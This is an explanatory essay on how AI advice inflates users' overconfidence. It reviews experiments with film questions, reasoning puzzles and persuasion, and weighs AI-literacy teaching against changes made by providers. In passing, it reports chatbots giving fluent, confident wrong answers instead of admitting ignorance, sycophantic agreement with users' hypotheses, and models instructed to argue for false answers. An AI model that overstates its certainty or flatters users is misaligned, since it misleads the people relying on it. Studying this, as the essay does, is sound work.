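# AI-literacy education and changes by AI providers as remedies for overconfidence caused by AI advice

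## What overconfidence from AI advice is, and the two kinds of remedy

People who ask an AI system for help often end up more confident in their answers than the answers' accuracy justifies. Psychologists call this overconfidence, and they were measuring it with quizzes long before chatbots existed. Chatbots are a new source of it because they answer almost any question immediately and fluently, even when they are wrong. One kind of remedy is to teach users how AI fails and how to judge their own knowledge. The other is for the companies that build and sell AI systems to change them.

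Suppose Paul half remembers the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway* and wants to know what its heroine, Monica, drives. He pictures something small and would put his chance of naming it at one in five, so he asks a chatbot. The language model Step 3.5 Flash answered this question with a 2007 Fiat 500, and added that the car reflects Monica's "practical and resourceful nature". Monica in fact drives a blue 2008 Toyota Aygo. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, also tried three better-known models, and all three were wrong: ChatGPT-5.5 said she drives a scooter, Gemini 3.5 Flash said she has no car of her own, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the wrong Toyota, citing an online database of cars in films. Paul sees only the Fiat answer, with its make, year and remark about Monica's character, and he writes it down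 feeling 90% sure, although before he asked he knew that he didn't know.

### Overconfidence and calibration

Paul's wrong answer about the Fiat does not by itself show that he is overconfident, because someone who is 90% sure should still be wrong one time in ten. Researchers therefore ask many questions and have people state after each answer how likely it is to be right. Overconfidence is the average stated confidence minus the share of correct answers. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy for the calibration* (2014), a psychology paper on number sense and probability judgments, takes this formula from work of the 1970s. If Paul answers ten film questions with the chatbot's help, states an average confidence of 80% and gets five right, his overconfidence is 80 minus 50, or 30 percentage points. A negative result would mean underconfidence.

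Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right at each level of confidence. When a perfectly calibrated person reports 70% confidence across a set of judgments, about 70% of them are correct (Koch, 2026, *Beyond the Steeper Curve*). A person can have no overconfidence on average and still be badly calibrated. For example, someone might give five answers at 90% confidence and get three right, then give five at 50% confidence and get four right. Their average confidence is 70% and seven of the ten answers are correct, so their overconfidence score is zero, even though they were overconfident in the first five answers and underconfident in the other five.

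AI advice can raise confidence without causing overconfidence. Without advice, Paul might get two out of ten questions right with an average confidence of 20%. If a chatbot raised him to eight right answers and 80% confidence, he would be four times as confident, but his overconfidence would still be zero. The problem arises when confidence rises and accuracy lags behind or falls, so an experiment on AI advice needs a comparison group that works without it.

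Measured overconfidence also depends on the choice of questions. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, argued that people judge the reliability of their own knowledge well as long as the questions are a representative sample of what they know about. On this view, a quiz full of trick questions makes people look more overconfident than they are in daily life. The same caution applies to studies of chatbot advice. Marcoccia and colleagues asked about minor visual details from films because online text seldom mentions them, so the model would almost always be wrong. Such questions are useful for studying how people respond to bad advice, but they would give a poor estimate of the average user's everyday overconfidence, and Marcoccia and colleagues do not use them for that.

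### Confidence in the AI, in an answer and in a score

"Confidence" can mean Paul's confidence in the chatbot, his confidence in the answer he writes down, or his estimate of how many answers he got right. These are easy to confuse, and a remedy that changes one may not change the others.

Confidence in the chatbot is close to what researchers call trust, an attitude towards the system. Paul might think chatbots are unreliable in general and still feel sure about the Fiat because the reply was specific. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier models in which people decide whether to rely on a machine by weighing how likely it is to be right, how likely they themselves are to be right, and what is at stake. A lesson that lowers trust scores on a questionnaire has changed how likely people think the machine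 is to be right. Whether the lesson also makes Paul less sure of the answer he writes down has to be measured separately.

Gigerenzer and colleagues argue that people use different information to judge their confidence in an answer and to estimate their score. For a single answer, they use clues about the subject, such as whether a German city has a team in the top football league, which suggests that the city is large. To estimate how many of the last 50 questions they got right, they use something else, such as how they usually do on similar tests. So Paul can state 80% confidence after each of ten questions and then guess that he got six right, without sensing a contradiction. If he actually got five right, his confidence in his answers is 30 percentage points too high and his estimated score is one question too high.

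Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), call a score estimate that is too high "overestimation". They distinguish it from "overplacement", wrongly believing oneself better than others, and "overprecision", being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. They object that confidence ratings for individual answers mix overestimation with overprecision, because a person who is too sure of having got a question right commits both errors. Asking about a whole set of questions helps to separate the two.

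Some experiments with AI collect both kinds of judgment. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), participants moved a confidence slider after each of 20 logic problems and estimated their total score at the end. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) also treats predicted score and confidence in each answer as separate outcomes. In that paper, however, the predicted score is subtracted from the actual one, so a positive number means that people underrated themselves. Anyone comparing studies has to check the order of subtraction.

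Answer-by-answer confidence ratings, unlike a single guess at the total score, can show whether people are surer when they are right than when they are wrong. Psychologists call this metacognitive sensitivity, where metacognition means monitoring one's own knowledge and thinking. Suppose two people each get five out of ten questions right, with an average confidence of 80%. One reports 80% every time, while the other reports 100% for the five right answers and 60% for the five wrong ones. Both are overconfident by 30 points, but the second person can tell which answers to check. *Designing Against Deskilling* measures this with a statistic called AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The person who always reports 80% scores 0.5, no better than chance, and the other scores 1.

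### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Reliance is what people do with advice, regardless of how they feel about it. Over-reliance means accepting AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting AI advice that is right. Both differ from overconfidence. Paul could copy down the Fiat while giving it a one-in-five chance of being right, which would be over-reliance without overconfidence. He could also ignore the chatbot and be overconfident in an answer he came up with himself.

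Counting how often people agree with an AI is a misleading way to measure their reliance on it, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) explain in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of such measures. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 pieces of advice and 80 are right. One user accepts exactly those 80. Another accepts 80 at random and so takes, on average, 64 right ones and 16 wrong ones. Both agree with the chatbot 80% of the time, but only the first distinguishes right advice from wrong.

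Reliance is also hard to measure when people would have given the AI's answer anyway. If Paul already believed that Monica drove a Fiat, his final answer doesn't show whether the chatbot influenced him. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that nobody can infer reliance when a person's first answer matches the advice. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed therefore use a two-step design, in which participants answer alone, then see the advice, then have a chance to revise. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* counts as over-reliance only those cases in which a person abandons a correct first answer for wrong advice. The ordinary definition also includes cases in which a person starts with a wrong answer and accepts a different wrong one.

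The computer scientists Fok and Weld object to grading people by outcomes at all, as Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu report in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a research synthesis from Microsoft. If a person is right 60% of the time on a task and the AI 99.999% of the time, it is sensible for them to accept the AI's answer when unsure, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. Grading by outcome marks that acceptance as over-reliance. The objection seems correct for single cases. It has less force against rates over many cases, where the harm from accepting wrong advice can be weighed against the benefit of accepting right advice. That comparison requires measuring both how often people accept wrong advice and how often they accept right advice.

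### Suspicion and discrimination

Suppose a user accepts 90% of the right advice an AI gives and 52% of the wrong advice. After a teacher or developer intervenes, over-reliance could drop in two ways. The user may become more suspicious of all advice, accepting 80% of the right advice and 36% of the wrong advice. Or the user may get better at spotting errors, still accepting 90% of the right advice but only 30% of the wrong advice. Researchers who measured only how often users accept wrong advice would count either result as a success.

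Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how well an observer picks out a signal from noise, separates being more suspicious of advice from being better at recognising errors in it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to advice, counting accepted right advice as a hit and accepted wrong advice as a false alarm. In this model, each piece of advice leaves the user with some impression of how sound it is, and the user accepts it if that impression is above a certain threshold. Right advice tends to leave a better impression than wrong advice, but the two overlap, like two bell curves side by side. Becoming more suspicious raises the threshold, which reduces both hits and false alarms, while becoming better at recognising errors moves the curves apart.

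The distance between the curves is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it as the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. It measures discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong, as distinct from a general readiness to accept or reject it. The formula is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

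where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: 0 for 50%, about 1.28 for 90%, about 0.05 for 52%. For the user at the start, d′ is 1.28 − 0.05, or 1.23. A d′ of zero would mean accepting right and wrong advice equally often.

| User | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | Handled correctly per 100, if 80 are right | Handled correctly per 100, if 50 are right |
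|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 52% | 1.23 | 82 | 69 |
| More suspicious | 80% | 36% | 1.20 | 77 | 72 |
| Better at telling right from wrong | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | 86 | 80 |

The last two columns count right advice accepted plus wrong advice rejected. With an AI that is right 80 times in 100, the suspicious user does worse than before, because they reject more additional right advice than wrong advice. With an AI that is right only half the time, the same suspicion improves the user's results. The break-even point for these numbers is an AI that is right about 62% of the time. Better discrimination helps in both cases. So a remedy that only makes users more suspicious could help with a weak model but do harm with a strong one, and models keep getting stronger.

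Berger and colleagues also compute the response bias c, which is minus half the sum of the two z-values. A negative c means a leaning towards acceptance. c is −0.67 for the user at the start, −0.24 for the suspicious user and −0.38 for the discriminating user. Because c rises in both cases, it cannot replace d′.

The formula assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide, and it fails when someone accepts all or none of the advice of one kind, because z is then infinite. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses a different method to draw a similar distinction between the loss caused by following the AI too often or too rarely and the loss caused by failing to tell cases apart. If an experiment reports neither analysis, comparing the two acceptance rates still shows roughly which kind of change took place.

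### Education and provider-side measures

The educational remedy is to teach people how AI systems fail and how to judge what they themselves know. Much of this teaching falls under AI literacy, the knowledge and skills needed to understand, use and critically evaluate AI systems. A lesson for Paul might explain that a language model learns mostly from text, that hardly anyone writes about what cars minor characters drive, and that the model will name a car anyway. He might then practise writing down his own answer and his confidence in it before asking the model. Marcoccia and colleagues list teaching about how and when models fail among the open questions their work leaves.

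A provider-side measure is a change that the developer or deployer of an AI system makes to the model's training or to the product around it. For example, *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) studies a system that declines some questions and tells the user so. If such a system declined Paul's question, it would not give him the answer "Fiat", and he would have only his hazy memory of a small car and his one-in-five chance.

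Ibrahim and colleagues sort the causes of over-reliance into features of the model, the system around it and the user. Provider-side measures target the model and the system, and education targets the user. The two kinds of remedy overlap somewhat. For example, a teacher can warn a class that chatbots make mistakes, and a developer can print the same warning under the chat box. The printed warning is a provider-side measure because the developer put it there, although any effect it has comes from teaching the user.

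Overconfidence, over-reliance, under-reliance and discrimination (d′) can be measured for both kinds of remedy, but they reveal different failures in each. A course may make people distrust everything a chatbot produces, which lowers over-reliance, raises under-reliance and leaves d′ unchanged. A model that declines to answer some questions gives less wrong advice, so its users may make fewer mistakes without getting better at recognising them. If it also declines questions it would have answered correctly, users lose good advice, but neither reliance rate will reflect the loss because they never had the chance to reject that advice. An experiment therefore also has to count how many questions people finally get right.

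## How access to an AI answer raises people's confidence

Paul went from a one-in-five chance to feeling 90% sure after reading the chatbot's reply about a Fiat. The usual explanation is that the reply arrives at once, in good prose, with a make and a year, so Paul never has to search his memory. If he had, he would have hesitated and drawn a blank, which people take as a sign that they don't know. Without that difficulty, he feels he knows enough to write down an answer where he would otherwise have left the line empty. Later he may forget that the Fiat came from the chatbot and count it among the things he knows.

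The evidence is best for the effect of fluent text. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked 420 students two-option questions about science, logic and probability, and then had an AI argue with them. On the last question, the AI always argued against a correct answer that the student felt very sure of. Some students chatted with it for up to five minutes, while others saw a single line stating the wrong answer. Of the students who chatted, 42% gave up their correct answer, compared with 17% of those who saw the single line. In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), seeing an AI's prediction made people more accurate, while adding an explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) found that agreement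 can have a similar effect when an AI fits its information to users' own hypotheses.

It is harder to show what happens when Paul decides to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues draw on 1996 work by the psychologists Koriat and Goldsmith, who found that people answer when their confidence clears a threshold, and raise the threshold when mistakes have worse consequences. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that having an AI answer available lowers the threshold. But the AI answer could instead raise Paul's confidence above an unchanged threshold, and an observer would see the same behavior in both cases. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether people stop saying "I don't know" because they trust the AI, because having an answer to hand makes it feel easy to commit to one, or because fluent text keeps them from feeling that they don't know.

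People may mistake a machine's knowledge for their own. Fisher, Goddu and Keil found in 2015 that searching the internet led people to overrate how well they could explain things. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, had people plan events such as a camping trip or a dinner party. In an experiment with 300 participants, those randomly given AI advice became more confident in themselves as well as in the AI. People who relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans but failed to check it properly and missed key information. The rise in self-confidence is consistent with people mistaking the AI's knowledge for their own, but it does not prove that they did, because participants may have been rating how well they planned with the AI's help. A stricter test would take the AI away and ask people how well they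 could plan alone. In a study by Fernandes and colleagues, participants also overestimated their scores on logic problems they had solved with AI.

### Six questions about films

Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone answered six questions like the one about Monica's car and could decline to answer any of them. "I don't know", a blank and random typing all counted as judgment suspension, while a hedged guess such as "green?" counted as an answer. In Study 1a, some participants could send each question to Step 3.5 Flash, though about one request in ten failed. From Study 1b onwards, they instead saw one of three replies the model had given earlier, so no request could fail. In Studies 2 to 4, some participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". In Study 4, the AI's reply appeared beside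 every question whether or not anyone asked for it.

| Study (participants) | Money at stake | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314) | No | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| 1b (310) | No | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| 2 (812) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (843) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
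| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (853) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With AI, "I don't know" answers nearly disappeared in every comparison, including Study 4, where participants had not chosen to consult the AI. This is also the situation of people using search engines that put an AI summary above the results. Without AI, the share of "I don't know" answers varied considerably between studies. It was lowest in Study 2, perhaps because participants rated their confidence after every question and felt pushed to guess. Study 3 omitted the ratings, and the share rose back to 32%.

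Press reports have mixed figures from these studies. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9% and confidence rose from 30% to 76%, which reads as though the same people showed all three changes. The "I don't know" figures come from Study 1b. The accuracy figures pool the conditions that offered no money in Studies 2 to 4, where 27.5% of answers were correct without AI and 9.2% with it. The confidence figures come from Study 2 alone, where "I don't know" answers fell from 17% to 1%.

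A lower threshold for answering can't fully explain the fall in accuracy, because the number of right answers fell by two-thirds. If the AI had only made people readier to guess, they would have given about as many right answers as they could without it, plus more wrong ones. People must have abandoned right answers, or never looked for them because they already had the AI's reply.

Copying the AI's replies would account for nearly all of this. One of the 18 stored replies described a green turtle, which counted as correct under the scoring rules, and another gave the football team white uniforms with dark blue trim, which may have passed as "white". Someone who copied a random reply to every question would therefore have scored between 6% and 11%. Participants with AI and no money at stake scored between 7% and 11%.

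The scoring also favoured people without AI to some degree, because it accepted vague answers. On the question about Monica's vehicle, a participant who vaguely remembered a car and wrote "a car" got the point, while one who copied "a 2007 Fiat 500" from the AI did not. Some of the lost accuracy therefore comes from people giving the AI's specific but wrong answer when their own vaguer answer would have been marked correct.

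Study 2 is the only one of the five with confidence ratings, so it is the only one in which overconfidence can be calculated.

| Condition in Study 2 | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money | 29.6% | 27.6% | 2.0 |
| AI, no money | 75.9% | 10.0% | 65.9 |
| No AI, money | 37.7% | 33.4% | 4.3 |
| AI, money | 73.5% | 17.3% | 56.2 |

Without AI, people were about 30% confident on average and answered about 28% of questions correctly. With AI, their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 66 percentage points, on questions chosen to make the model fail. These averages count questions that people declined to answer as not correct. If everyone who declined reported zero confidence, overconfidence without AI would be 2.4 points among the questions people answered, so the comparison would hardly change.

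### What money changed

People who stood to gain or lose money asked the AI less often than people who did not. Over six questions, they asked it 4.9 times instead of 5.4 in Study 2, and 4.5 times instead of 5.3 in Study 3. With AI available, they also got more answers right in all three studies that used money. Money had a weaker effect on how often people answered "I don't know". It made no reliable difference in Study 2, increased these answers both with and without AI in Study 3, and reliably increased them only with AI in Study 4. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on "I don't know" answers, but the data did not support this.

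Payments that penalized wrong answers did not reliably lower the confidence of people with AI, which averaged 75.9% without payments and 73.5% with them. Answering made sense only for someone with a better than even chance of being right, so people who felt 73.5% sure were acting sensibly on what they believed. Their mistake was being too confident. At the accuracy they achieved, the average participant with AI would have lost about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about 7 cents for the average participant without AI. Saying "I don't know" six times would have cost nothing.

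Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgment but not their ability to do so. The results partly support this. Some people could do better than copy the AI, because they did so when a few cents depended on it. But participants with both AI and a payment at stake still got only 14% to 17% right, compared with 27% to 33% for those with a payment at stake and no AI. Larger payments might have closed that gap, but many participants may also have been unable to tell that the AI was wrong. Someone who remembers nothing about Monica's car has no basis for rejecting the answer "Fiat", whatever the payment.

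### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026) had already found a similar pattern in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, with an AI that was right about half the time. They call it cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, where people hand part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, and keep thinking about the rest.

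Their three experiments covered 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials, each one person's attempt at one problem. The problems came from an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a tempting wrong answer. The original test's best-known question asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think of ten cents, but the answer is five. Participants could consult GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong one to others, each with a short justification.

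In Study 1, participants with access to the chat opened it on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they accepted 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones. Secondary reports give different figures for wrong answers, and the paper itself also gives 73.2%, which pools all three experiments. Both the 79.8% and 73.2% figures leave out problems on which people never opened the chat. If those are included, participants in Study 1 accepted the wrong answer on about 42% of the problems where the AI's answer was wrong.

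People without AI solved 45.8% of the problems and rated their confidence at 65.3%. People with access solved 71.0% when the AI was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, or about 51% overall, and rated their confidence at 77.0%. Overconfidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy, was therefore about 20 points without AI and 26 with it. The increase is far smaller than the 64 points in the film study because here the AI's right answers raised accuracy too. Each person gave a single confidence rating for the whole test. In Study 3, people rated their confidence in each answer, and they were about as confident when the AI had been wrong as when it had been right.

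Shaw and Nave count every accepted wrong answer as "surrender", which infers a state of mind from an outcome. A participant who read the AI's justification, thought it over and found it convincing is counted the same as one who entered the answer without thinking about it. The experiments show how often people took wrong advice, but much less about how hard they thought first.

### Telling people when they are wrong

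In Study 3, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each right answer, entered them in a $20 lottery, and told them after each problem whether they had got it right. Acceptance of wrong advice fell from 80.0% to 57.7%, while acceptance of right advice rose from 87.6% to 92.2%, so people had not simply become more suspicious. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong, calculated as d′, rose from about 0.3 to about 1.2.

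It isn't clear what these participants learned. They also did much better on a problem they had to solve without AI, getting it right 64.2% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the others. They may therefore have caught the AI's errors because they were working harder on the puzzles, not because they understood the AI better. Their confidence also didn't reliably fall. The same people received both the money and the feedback, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

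Jones and colleagues tested feedback without money. In each of five conversations with a student, GPT-4.5 tried to persuade the student of an assigned answer. In their third experiment, it argued for the right answers in the first four conversations with some students and for wrong answers with others. In the fifth, it argued for a wrong answer with every student.

Among students who learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant with the good record persuaded 67% on the last question, and the one with the bad record persuaded 21%. Among students who received no feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be chance, so four wrong answers in a row did not appear to reduce the assistant's influence. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students rated the always-wrong assistant as mistaken more often than the always-right one, but they followed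 both equally often on the last question.

Feedback did not make people well calibrated either. Every student in Jones and colleagues' first experiment received feedback, but on the last question, which each student had felt very unsure about, average confidence rose from 21% to 76% after the conversation, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. Zero on the confidence scale means a toss-up between the two options, so the rise is equivalent to going from an estimated chance of being right of about 60% to one of about 88%.

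People can learn quickly when they get feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants got steadily better at predicting from an AI's stated confidence whether its answer was right, even in a version where higher confidence meant lower accuracy. But as Jones and colleagues point out, people seldom get such feedback in everyday life. They mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know. The results of financial or dietary advice arrive late and have many causes, and some historical or political questions are never settled. Feedback is thus a third remedy, alongside teaching people and changing the model. Teachers and developers could each supply some of it, but only for questions whose answers somebody can check.

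### Cases where AI did not inflate confidence

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave hard biology problems to people with little or no training in the subject. Some could use several leading language models, and others only the internet. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and it also raised confidence. Both groups were badly overconfident, but the people with AI were better calibrated. When they reported 100% confidence, they scored about 45% on average, compared with about 35% for the others.

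The conditions were quite unlike those of a film quiz. Participants could work for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks and compare one model with another, and 83% of those with AI tried to verify its answers. The study was also small, with ten people doing the written tasks and 47 the programming ones. Better calibration at a given level of confidence does not guarantee less overconfidence on average. People with AI may have reported high confidence more often, and both groups were most poorly calibrated when their confidence was high.

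AI help does not always raise people's confidence, even when it makes them more accurate. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) tested people on videos, including some people who had not seen the relevant part. Their answers were much more accurate with AI help, but their confidence was virtually the same with and without it.

Confidence can even fall after people see AI advice. Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School had 440 people play a money-sharing game, predict how much the other player had given them, and then look at an estimate labelled as coming from AI. Salvador (2026) reports in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* that the researchers set this estimate above or below each person's own prediction. Confidence dropped afterwards, most of all among people who rejected the advice. Everyone received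 advice, so the study can't show how much confidence would have changed if people had merely had to answer twice.

The film experiments seem to show the opposite, possibly because their participants started from a different position. Soleimanof and Neufeld's participants had already committed to a number when they saw a bare figure that contradicted it. Many people in the film studies had no answer of their own, and the AI gave them one in a full sentence. If this explains the difference, AI advice inflates confidence most where people know least. Nobody has yet tested this by giving the same advice to people with and without a prior answer.

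### Is it rational to defer?

Fok and Weld's objection, that accepting a reliable tool's answer can be sensible even when the answer turns out to be wrong, applies to these experiments too. Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", and their figures support this. Their chatbot was wrong half the time, so someone who copied its every answer would have solved about 50% of the problems, slightly more than the 45.8% that people solved alone.

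Marcoccia and colleagues tried to rule out this defence of deferring to AI by using one that was nearly always wrong. Deferring to it usually led to wrong answers, but that doesn't make deferring unreasonable, because the participants had no way of knowing how bad the AI was. They received no feedback, and many had presumably used better chatbots. The newer models that Marcoccia and colleagues tried got several of the other film questions right. A participant who expects a chatbot to be right 75% of the time, and who would get 28% right alone, ought to copy the chatbot and feel about 75% sure, which is almost exactly what participants did.

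Two results count against this generous interpretation. If people consulted the AI because they had judged it more reliable than themselves, paying them for accuracy should have made them consult it at least as often, but they consulted it less. The drop was less than one request in six questions, so it can show only that some of the deference was careless. The second result comes from the last question in Jones and colleagues' third experiment. Students started out 95% confident, which on the same reading of the scale means a 97.5% chance of being right. Switching on the AI's word alone would make sense only if the AI were right more often than that, yet between 38% and 48% of students without feedback switched after a conversation. Yielding to a good argument can be reasonable, but the arguments in these conversations were for false answers, and about one student in six switched after reading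 a single line with no argument.

The objection is a fairly good defence of the users, many of whom were applying a habit that serves them on ordinary questions. But their overconfidence is still not harmless, since a chatbot's reply reads much the same whether or not it can answer the question.

Little is known about how much overconfidence remains when the AI is usually right, but Shaw and Nave's figures allow a rough guess. If people used an AI that was right 90% of the time exactly as they used the one in Study 1, and stayed 77% confident, they would be 67% correct and overconfident by 10 points, half as much as people working alone. With an AI that was right about 66% of the time, they would be as overconfident as people working alone. But confidence might well rise with a better AI, and Koch reads the wider evidence as showing that language models can improve people's work while making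 them worse at judging it.

Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge the same gap, saying they don't know whether "I don't know" answers would fall as much if the AI were usually right. Testing this would require an experiment that varies the AI's accuracy, say from 60% to 95%, includes a group without AI, lets people decline to answer, and asks for their confidence in every answer. Jones and colleagues' first experiment gives one reason to expect trouble from an accurate AI. An assistant that had been right four times in a row persuaded students of a false answer in 96% of cases, compared with 71% for an assistant that had been right only half the time.

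## The argument for education rather than changes to the model, and the case against it

If a chatbot with a perfect record is the most persuasive when it finally errs, as in Jones and colleagues' first experiment, then improving the model may leave its users more exposed to the errors that remain. That is one reason to start with the users instead. The full argument for doing so has four premises:

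1. The error lies partly in how people judge their own knowledge, so a more accurate model would not remove it.
2. Nobody can count on developers to make products that admit doubt.
3. People can learn to do better.
4. Schools and public programmes can reach enough people.

Experiments with models that state their uncertainty, and with products that make people think before they accept an answer, are relevant to premise 1. If such changes brought users' confidence into line with their accuracy, teachers would have little left to correct. Premise 2 depends on what developers stand to gain or lose by admitting doubt. Studies of literacy tests, warnings, single lessons and longer courses are relevant to premise 3, and figures on who teaches AI literacy and how many people they reach are relevant to premise 4.

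### Who makes the argument

In *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words*, an opinion essay for *Education Week*, Wineburg and Ziv (2025) come close to making the whole argument. The three words are "I don't know". Their organisation, the Digital Inquiry Group, began at Stanford University and writes school lessons on judging sources. They tell educators not to wait for AI companies to fix their models, citing OpenAI researchers on how training rewards a confident guess at least as well as admitting ignorance. They argue that teachers can act now with lessons they already have.

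Those lessons imitate professional fact-checkers, who open new tabs to find out who is behind an unfamiliar website before they read it. Students tend to do the opposite. In a pilot study, the group showed students a ChatGPT answer that cited no sources, and one student praised it for touching on everything you could think to ask. Wineburg and Ziv say that a few hours of teaching can get students to pay more attention to where information comes from. This supports premise 3 only in part, because paying attention to sources differs from knowing how likely one's own answer is to be right. A student who had taken the lessons and was in Paul's position would leave the chatbot and look for a picture of Monica's car. If the search turned up nothing, the lesson would have worked only if the student then went back to being unsure.

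Wineburg and Ziv also want schools to slow down and use less AI in the classroom. They compare much current AI teaching to putting students in a Formula 1 car before they have a licence.

Joelle Renstrom, who teaches at Boston University, writes in WBUR's *AI makes us overestimate our knowledge and performance* (2026) that the obvious answer is for the companies to fix the problem, but that they are unlikely to. Renstrom's students assess their own performance on every essay, and the assessment should roughly match the grade. This is closer to the skill Paul lacks, since the students judge their own work and then find out how accurate their judgment was. Renstrom believes the habit carries over to other classes and careers, but offers no measurements.

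Marcoccia and colleagues supply premise 1. They end their paper by suggesting that the future of human judgment "may ultimately depend less on making AI more accurate" than on people's readiness to recognise the limits of what they know and to act on them. They leave open whether AI-literacy courses would help preserve that readiness. Other things might preserve it too. A payment of a few cents did so to a small extent in their experiments, and a developer might do so by redesigning the product.

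Their sentence also contrasts human judgment with the accuracy of AI, but a model can express doubt more often without becoming more accurate. Step 3.5 Flash could have declined to answer with the same lack of information about Monica's car. Premise 1 therefore gives no reason to prefer education to a model that declines to answer, so that reason has to come from premise 2.

### Knowing about a flaw and acting on it

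The first objection is to premise 3. *I know very well, but all the same…* (2026), an essay published by 4TU.Ethics, an ethics centre shared by several Dutch universities, argues that knowing a chatbot is a mechanism is necessary but does not protect people, because the problem is often what they want and not what they know. The essay opens with an example from the mid-1960s. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him spend months building ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist, and she knew what it was. After typing only a few lines to it, she still wanted him to leave the room.

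The essay is about harmful attachment to chatbots, and its argument applies less well to overconfidence. Weizenbaum's secretary wanted a private conversation, and nothing she knew about the program took that wish away. Paul has no wish for the car to be a Fiat, but he may well want to be done with the question. If so, a lecture on language models will not change that, whereas a penalty for wrong answers might. The film experiments fit this only in part. Putting money at stake made people with AI more accurate but not reliably less sure of their answers, which suggests that wanting to finish is not the whole explanation.

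Jones and colleagues' students came closer to knowing better without acting on it. Those without feedback noticed some of an assistant's errors, but this did not make them follow it less. They may have ignored what they noticed, as the 4TU essay would predict, or they may have noticed that the assistant was often wrong without being able to tell when. A teacher could help with the second problem by having students practise on right and wrong answers, but teaching them more facts about AI would not help with either.

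The essay argues mainly against the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest, who, with colleagues, defends a more demanding kind of teaching. *Critical AI*, a page on Guest's website olivia.science, defines critical AI literacy as the knowledge needed for "an expert-level critical perspective", including the ability to tell hype from sound computer science. *Contra Literacy-Laundering* (Ray and Guest, 2026) calls "AI literacy" as schools and universities now teach it a symptom of the confusion it is supposed to cure. Guest and the 4TU author agree that ordinary AI literacy falls short, but disagree about whether deeper knowledge would protect people. If Guest is right, premise 4 becomes much harder to defend, because bringing a whole population to expert level is a different task from giving it a few lessons.

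An easier response is to teach people about their own psychology. Mishra (2025), in *Hardwired for Connection*, points out that users of AI companions already know they are not talking to a person, and argues for a "cognitive literacy" that would help them recognise their psychological weak points. For Paul, the equivalent would be learning that a fluent reply that gives a make and a year leaves people feeling they know the answer. That may be more useful to him than learning how the model works, but it is still knowledge about a flaw, so the 4TU objection applies.

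### Prompting around a fault in the model

Education can also mean teaching people to give chatbots better instructions. Wineburg and Ziv mention the information expert Mike Caulfield, who has shown that asking a chatbot to weigh the evidence for and against a claim can produce a much better reply than asking for a simple answer. The reply will often mention that experts disagree.

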